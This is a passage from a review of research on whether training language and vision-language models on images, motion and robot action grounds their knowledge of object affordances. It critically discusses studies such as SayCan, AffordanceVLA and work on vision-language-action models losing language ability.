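| Pleasantness | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.19 |

Across all 18 features, the strength of a feature's link with vision explained 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26 per cent. One would expect this pattern if training on images had helped, but GPT-3.5 had done so badly on some of the visual features that GPT-4 had the most room to improve on them.

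These models are also not matched pairs, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge makes the effect of images hard to isolate. They report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text, performed comparably to GPT-4. A model can therefore reach this level of agreement without images, which weakens the case that GPT-4 needed them.

The results for action are mixed. GPT-4 agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another on all seven non-sensory features, four of the six senses, and two of the five motor features, including hand and arm actions, the feature most relevant to handling objects. Gemini, which had trained on video as well as pictures, did not reach that standard on any motor feature.

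Even if a model's ratings of hand use matched people's perfectly, this would show only a little knowledge of affordances. The ratings measure how much people use their hands with a cup, not whether they lift it, fill it or turn it over, so a model could rate cups and door handles equally accurately without any information about which one holds water. Training on images may well improve a model's knowledge of what is visible without improving its knowledge of what an action requires or causes.

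### Lost skills and missing pictures

Training on images can also make a language model worse at language. Qin and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier comparisons, with more reports of harm than of benefit. FLAVA gained about 8 points on a set of language tests, while Molmo did worse than the Qwen model it came from on a broad test of knowledge. A VLM could therefore learn something about cups from photographs and still score the same as its text-only counterpart, because it had become worse at reading the questions.

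Developers can prevent this loss by leaving the language model's parameters unchanged, as Meta did. But written questions then can't measure what the VLM learned from images, because that information is in parts of the system that work only when it receives a picture. Testing what it learned therefore requires pictures, and the text-only partner can't process them. Researchers can give the partner a written description instead, but a description such as "the cup is upside down" states what the VLM has to recognize from the picture.

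A better experiment would train three copies of one language model on the same captions. The first would get no pictures, the second the matching pictures, and the third the same pictures in shuffled order. All three would then answer written requests such as the one about the kettle, with the cup described as upright in some versions and draining by the sink in others. If the second copy improved more than the other two, neither the extra text nor the added image-processing parts could explain the difference. The researchers would have to let the language model's own parameters change during training, and check separately whether it had lost any language skill.

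A fourth copy could learn from video. Yang and colleagues attribute the small gains in their study partly to still images, which mostly show surface features, and recommend video among other kinds of data. A clip of someone turning a cup over and then filling it shows the order of events, which a photograph leaves out. Yang and colleagues also describe a 2021 study in which Tian Yun and colleagues compared VideoBERT, which learns from video, and VisualBERT, which learns from images, with text-only versions of the same models. Neither video nor images produced a significant advantage on the tasks, which included questions about physical common sense. Both models are small and old by current standards, so a larger model trained on many more videos might do better.

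## Systems that learn or act from affordances

Some researchers give a system information about affordances and measure what changes. The system might get better at acting, such as picking up a cup, or at understanding language, such as working out which object "something to pour this into" refers to. Most of the evidence concerns action. Neither ability requires the other, so a robot can grasp a cup well without relating it to any word.

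### Learning affordances by predicting motion

In *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations* (2022), Merullo, Eickhoff and colleagues tested whether a network could learn affordances without labels for them. They simulated 39 objects, including balls, bottles, bowls and books, in an empty room. In each simulation, they pushed or threw one object and recorded its position 60 times a second for up to four seconds. Each position consisted of the object's centre and the eight corners of an imaginary box around it. The network received the first part of a movement and had to predict what came next.

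As in the tests of DINO and CLIP, the researchers then kept the network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations for each of six affordances. These are the percentages of correct answers on objects left out of training, where guessing would give 50:

| Affordance | 3D positions | 3D positions and pictures | 2D video | 3D positions, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
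| Slide | 59.2 | 63.7 | 59.6 | 61.2 |
| Roll | 66.5 | 69.0 | 56.0 | 66.3 |
| Stack | 64.7 | 65.7 | 58.0 | 63.4 |
| Contain | 66.5 | 65.2 | 58.2 | 59.3 |
| Grasp by wrapping a hand around it | 67.2 | 66.3 | 62.9 | 63.4 |
| Bounce | 82.6 | 79.7 | 73.9 | 76.0 |

The network with 3D positions and pictures beat the one trained on video by 3 to 13 points. It did so even for stacking and containing, which never happened in the simulations.

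However, an untrained network with random settings also beat the video network on all six affordances when given 3D positions, so much of the advantage came from the data format. Training on positions added about 7 points for containing and bouncing but almost nothing for rolling, and it made sliding slightly worse. The simulator supplied exact coordinates, which web photographs and videos lack. The video network also had a different design and only 2,376 training clips, so its weak results are little evidence of what a model could learn from millions of videos.

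The result for containing is less impressive than it sounds, because the box positions don't show whether an object is hollow. A box drawn around a bowl looks the same as one drawn around a solid block of that size. The network could only have used proportions and movements that the containers in this small set happened to share.

The evidence for rolling is better. Merullo and colleagues reran ten simulations with one feature changed at a time, such as the object's mass or starting point. Stopping an object from rotating had the largest effect on whether the classifier labelled it as rolling or sliding. Rotation is the right feature, since an object has to rotate to roll. The distance travelled also had some influence, probably because rolling objects in the training data tended to go further.

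The network was trained without language. The word "roll" was used only as a label for the classifier, so the experiment shows that motion data contain something the word could be connected to, but it does not make that connection. Each object also had the same labels regardless of its position. The two mugs were labeled as sliding but not rolling, although a mug on its side may roll.

### Matching an unfamiliar object to a known one

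Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky started from the opposite end, with affordances that people had already written down in VoxML. Their affordance embeddings borrow a method for learning word vectors from text. In the original method, a network learns to predict which words occur near a given word. Here it learns to predict which habitats and affordances occur together in the same object's entry. "Upright" might go with "put something in it, and it contains that thing", for example. The method then works as follows:

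1. Each habitat and each affordance gets a vector of 200 numbers.
2. An object's vector is the average of the vectors for its habitats and affordances. The object's name plays no part.
3. A classifier learns to name the known objects from their vectors.
4. Given the vector of an object it was not trained on, the classifier returns the known object that fits best.

The researchers left out each of the 17 objects in turn. They asked seven people to list the two objects most similar to each object in structure and use, and used the answers to group the objects into six clusters. A match counted as correct if both objects were in the same cluster.

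| Method | Correct matches (%) |
|---|---|
| Word vectors from text (word2vec) | 48.4 |
| Word vectors from text (GloVe) | 50.2 |
| Counting shared habitats and affordances | 66.7 |
| Embeddings of habitats only | 78.8 |
| Embeddings of habitats and affordances | 81.2–84.7 |

The range in the last row covers two classifier designs. Each made 85 predictions, so adding affordances to habitats produced only two more correct matches for one design and five more for the other.

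The comparison with word vectors favours the embeddings because the people judging similarity were told to consider what one can do with the objects. The clusters are also a weak standard, because Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky turned people's answers into coordinates using each object's position in a vocabulary list whose order has no meaning. If they used the alphabetical order printed in their paper, "bottle" and "bowl" would be close together partly because of their spelling.

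A test with a plate, which was not among the 17 objects, is easier to interpret. With habitats alone, one classifier matched the plate only to a book, which has a similar shape and grip. With affordances added, it matched the plate to a cup and a bottle. The word vectors most often matched it to a ball or a spoon.

The researchers connected this to conversation through Diana, an on-screen character that follows spoken instructions and gestures. When a person points at a bottle that Diana has no word for and asks what it is, the program replies, "I don't know, but I can grasp it like a cup." The person says "Grab it", and Diana does. Diana can also try several ways of holding a plate, ask the person which is right, and ask for a gesture to stand for it. Afterwards, the person can use the gesture to tell Diana to hold a plate that way.

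This links a new symbol to an action, which is grounding in a fairly strict sense. But the scores measure how well the program matched objects, not how well Diana understood people. The new object also came with its habitats and affordances already specified. A system using a camera would have to infer that the bottle was hollow and upright, which is the harder part.

### How SayCan chooses an action

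A language model asked to help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if there isn't one in the room. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built a robot system called SayCan to deal with this. The robot had one arm, a wheeled base and a fixed list of skills with short names, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". SayCan chooses among them like this:

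1. A language model, PaLM, receives the request and gives each skill's name a probability of being the right next step.
2. A value function estimates, from the robot's camera image, the probability that each skill would succeed at that moment.
3. SayCan multiplies the two numbers for each skill, and the robot performs the skill with the highest product.
4. SayCan adds that skill to the text given to the language model and repeats the process until "done" wins.

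In symbols, if i is the instruction, s the current situation and ℓ the name of a skill, the robot performs the skill with the highest

p(ℓ is the right next step | i) × p(ℓ succeeds | s)

The value function comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The reward was 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. If a skill succeeds with probability p, its average reward is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p, so a program that learns to predict the average reward has learned the chance of success. Ahn and colleagues call this an affordance function. It is an affordance in Gibson's sense because it depends on both the surroundings and the robot's abilities.

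Suppose someone says, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and no sponge is in view. The numbers here are invented:

| Skill | Right next step | Would succeed now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.016 |

The language model alone would rank picking up a sponge first, even though the robot can't see one. The product of the two scores favours finding a sponge first. Picking up the apple ranks last because it is easy but doesn't help with a spill. Once the robot has found a sponge, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.85, and that skill would then rank first. The project's web page, also titled *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, shows a real case in which the affordance score overrode the language model's ranking in this way.

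Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a copy of an office kitchen. Three people judged each plan and each performance, which counted as correct if at least two of them agreed. The plans were correct for 84 per cent of the instructions, and the robot carried out 74 per cent. In the real kitchen, these figures fell to 81 and 60 per cent. Robots and language models have changed a great deal since 2022, so these results are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison with and without affordances is still useful.

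Without the value function, correct plans fell from 84 to 67 per cent, so the share of wrong plans doubled. The largest fall, from 64 to 18 per cent, was on instructions that tested whether the system took account of the robot's situation. For example, "Put the coke on the counter" was given at different stages of the task, and a robot already holding the can shouldn't go looking for one. There were only 11 of these instructions, so the fall is from seven correct plans to two.

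The choice of language model mattered nearly as much. Replacing PaLM with FLAN, an older and smaller model, cut the share of correct plans to 70 per cent. Ahn and colleagues attributed 65 per cent of SayCan's errors with PaLM to the language model and 35 per cent to the affordance scores.

### Does filtering actions count as understanding?

SayCan's affordance score can improve the robot's choices without changing the language model's understanding of any word, because PaLM's parameters stayed fixed. The score also doesn't depend on the instruction, as the formula shows, so "pick up the apple" gets the same chance of success whether the person asked for an apple or for anything but an apple.

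SayCan had trouble with requests such as "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". The apple is within reach and easy to hold, so the affordance score is no reason to reject it. Ahn and colleagues got better results by having the language model write a short explanation of the request before choosing, a change to the language side of the system.

But choosing the right object or action in context is arguably part of understanding what someone means. Listeners holding a hook understood an instruction differently, although they learned no new meaning for "put". If that counts as understanding in people, it is hard to say why it shouldn't count when a program combines a request with information about what a robot can do.

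The choice of affordance matters, though. In the kettle request, for example, the cup is full of pencils and there is an empty bowl beside it. The language model gives "pick up the cup" 0.6 and "pick up the bowl" 0.3. The robot can lift either one with probability 0.9, so the products are 0.54 and 0.27, and it passes the cup. SayCan's affordance score measures whether the robot can lift the object, but the request depends on whether the speaker can pour water into it. If the score measured that instead, it might be 0.05 for the cup and 0.9 for the bowl. The products would then be 0.03 and 0.27, and the robot would pass the bowl.

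This would be much closer to Gorniak and Roy's idea that words select among possible actions, but Ahn and colleagues' results don't show that SayCan can do it. In "Put the coke on the counter", the words refer to the same can and the same counter throughout the task, and only the robot's next step changes. The results are therefore good evidence of better planning but weaker evidence of better interpretation. The reply is sound in principle, but it needs tests in which affordances determine which object the speaker means.

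### Predicting affordances on the way to a movement

Newer robots often use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a VLM trained further to produce movements. If a VLA has to predict affordances during training, they can influence its parameters, unlike in SayCan, where affordances don't affect the language model's parameters.

*AffordanceVLA* (Yu, You and colleagues, 2026) adds such a step to Pi0, an existing VLA. One part of the model processes the picture and the instruction. A second predicts which object to act on, where to touch it, and its three-dimensional shape and position. A third uses all of this to produce the movement. The researchers first trained the affordance part on 8.8 million examples, mostly derived from existing image collections, while keeping the language part frozen. They then trained the whole model on simulated robot data with affordance labels, and finally on the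 tasks in each test.

An ablation study measured the effect of removing pieces of the affordance step. LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks. In CALVIN, a robot gets five instructions in a row in a setting it was not trained in, and the score is the average number it completes.

| Version | LIBERO success (%) | CALVIN tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 95.8 | 4.33 |
| Without predicting which object | 94.6 | 4.20 |
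| Without predicting where to touch | 93.2 | 4.13 |
| Without predicting shape and position | 93.7 | 4.01 |
| All three, but with no exchange between them | 90.3 | 3.89 |
| No affordance step | 92.4 | 3.93 |
| Affordance part frozen after the first stage | 67.1 | 2.83 |
| Original Pi0 | 94.4 | 3.84 |

Removing the whole step lowered performance by 3.4 points on LIBERO and 0.4 of a task on CALVIN. The version without it also was not trained on the 8.8 million examples, so the drop could come from less training data as well as from the lack of an affordance step. On LIBERO, that version scored lower than the original Pi0, the full model's starting point, which the full model beat by only 1.4 points.

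Affordance labels did not help when the model handled the three predictions separately. With the same labels and data as the full model, this version did slightly worse than the one with no affordance step. Freezing the affordance part hurt performance far more. These results fit Yu and colleagues' conclusion that a robot has to learn affordances together with movement, but they provide no evidence about how the model understands words.

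Some of their other tests come closer to testing language understanding. They gave a real robot different instructions in the same starting scene, such as taking something from a drawer or closing it. In 15 attempts at each task, AffordanceVLA took the object out 13 times and closed the drawer 15 times, while Pi0 took it out seven times and closed the drawer six times. When Pi0 had to press the button on a toaster, it often closed its gripper as if it were still picking something up.

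The gap does not by itself isolate how well each model follows instructions, though Yu and colleagues say it does because the scene was the same. The two models had different training, and pressing a button requires a different movement from picking something up, so Pi0 might have failed because it had not learned to press buttons well. It would help to run the version without the affordance step on the same scenes.

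A test with altered instructions raises a similar problem. AffordanceVLA succeeded on 86.5 per cent of them, compared with 65.6 for Pi0. But Pi0.5, a newer model without this affordance step, got 86.3, and a version of AffordanceVLA that had the affordance examples but skipped the simulated robot data got only 55.8. Increasing the affordance examples from 3 million to 8.8 million raised success on altered instructions from about 77 to 87 per cent. This is the study's best evidence that affordance examples help a robot respond to language, although the gain could come from the extra training rather than the affordance content.

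Yu and colleagues hypothesize that affordance labels keep the language part of the model from deteriorating while the model learns to move.

In *VLAff*, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026) used about 204,000 episodes of first-person video. Their programs extracted where a hand touched an object, how the hand was shaped, and how it moved afterwards. The researchers also erased the hands from the images, so the model had to predict the contact from the object and the instruction alone.

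Without training on the specific tasks, robots using VLAff succeeded in 68 per cent of attempts in real kitchens, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method. In simulation, the earlier method did slightly better, with 85 per cent to VLAff's 83. The real-kitchen tests covered only five tasks. A separate VLM also supplied the rough direction of each movement, so it may have been partly responsible for interpreting words such as "open".

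In another experiment, a robot learned to open a fridge by trial and error, with rewards for following VLAff's predictions. When Oh and colleagues removed the prediction of where to touch, the robot never learned to open it, which is strong evidence that the contact point was useful for that task. Removing the predicted hand shape mattered much less, probably because a human grip doesn't transfer well to a two-fingered gripper. They did not test whether predicting the contact point improved the model's understanding of instructions.

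### What learning to move does to language

In most of the studies here, the immediate effect of training a VLM on robot data was to make its language worse, though one might expect an improvement if acting on objects grounds words. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compared the VLM PaliGemma with two VLAs built from it. All three were tested on general questions about pictures, on questions about the state of objects in robot settings, and on LIBERO. The last column is the average of three sets of tasks.

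| Model | General questions (%) | Object state (%) | Robot tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 44.4 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 9.9 | 15.5 | 80.0 |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 91.3 |
| PaliGemma merged with π0-FAST | 28.9 | 29.7 | 71.4 |
| PaliGemma merged with π0.5 | 48.7 | 32.3 | 90.2 |

Learning to move made both models far worse at answering questions, including questions about the state of objects, the kind of information that makes up a habitat. π0.5 got worse even though its developers had included language tasks in its training.

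The last two rows show a repair. Aissi and colleagues subtracted PaliGemma's parameters from those of the VLA, which gave the change that robot training had made. They split this change into many components Δₖ and learned how much of each to keep:

merged model = PaliGemma + Σ αₖΔₖ

The merged model is PaliGemma if every α is 0 and the VLA if every α is 1. With a separate α for each component, the merged version of π0.5 recovered most of its ability to answer general questions and lost almost none of its skill with LIBERO tasks. Language and movement can therefore share one set of parameters. But the merged models did not beat PaliGemma on any of the language measures, so there is no sign that learning to move helped them answer these questions. The method also doesn't show that the knowledge survived inside the VLA, because it adds PaliGemma's parameters back in.

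*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training only on robot data cut Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, from 88.87 to 0.04 per cent. Random yes-or-no answers would score much higher, so the model may have stopped giving usable answers rather than lost all the knowledge behind them. Mixing equal amounts of question-answering and robot data did not prevent the damage.

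In *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) tested seven vision-language-action models (VLAs) by having simulated robots answer questions without words. The robot answers each question by putting a cube on one of two pictures. They ran each of 1,720 questions twice, with the pictures swapped the second time, so a robot that always chose the left picture would score 50 per cent. The VLAs did well with simple concepts but fell further behind their original VLMs on richer ones. Models whose training had included questions about pictures tended to keep more of the original VLM's knowledge.

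Kachaev and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on each layer of the VLAs to predict the right answer. The information was clearest in the middle layers and weaker near the output. This is direct evidence that a model can represent the right answer and still make the robot put the cube on the wrong picture. The 12 categories of question included the state and attributes of objects but not affordances, so the test doesn't show whether knowledge of object use fades in the same way.

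The damage may come from how developers represent movements. Many VLAs use rarely used tokens or a newly added component, neither of which resembles anything in the VLM's earlier training. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead represents movements as ordinary text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters". This made it possible to train the model by changing only a small number of parameters. The trained model kept more than 85 per cent of the original VLM's performance on questions about pictures and handled some robot tasks that required knowledge from outside the robot data.

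Other methods also seem to limit the loss. *LangForce* (2026) found that its standard VLA could no longer hold a coherent conversation, while a version trained to make its movements depend more strongly on the instruction still could, though it offers only example conversations as evidence. *Embodied-R1.5* (2026) reports that training on tasks for robots preserved a model's general visual ability, but its robot-control results come from a separate version trained to produce movements, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of learning to move.

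All of these studies measure how much language ability a model loses, and few could have detected the gain expected from grounding. General questions about pictures rarely depend on how heavy a jug is or whether a cup is the right way up. Robot data are also narrow, with a lot of picking up and putting down, so a model would learn about only a few affordances from them.

*BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) provides part of a better test. It keeps the scene fixed, changes the instruction, and scores finding the right target separately from completing the movement. Its instructions concern direction, distance and size, but a version for affordances could use the kettle request and change whether the cup is empty, overturned or full of pencils. Researchers could then compare two copies of a VLM, one of which had learned to pour through a method that protects its language ability, such as Hancock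 and colleagues'. If the copy that had learned to pour chose the right container more often, even when it only had to name the container, learning to act would have improved its understanding of the request.
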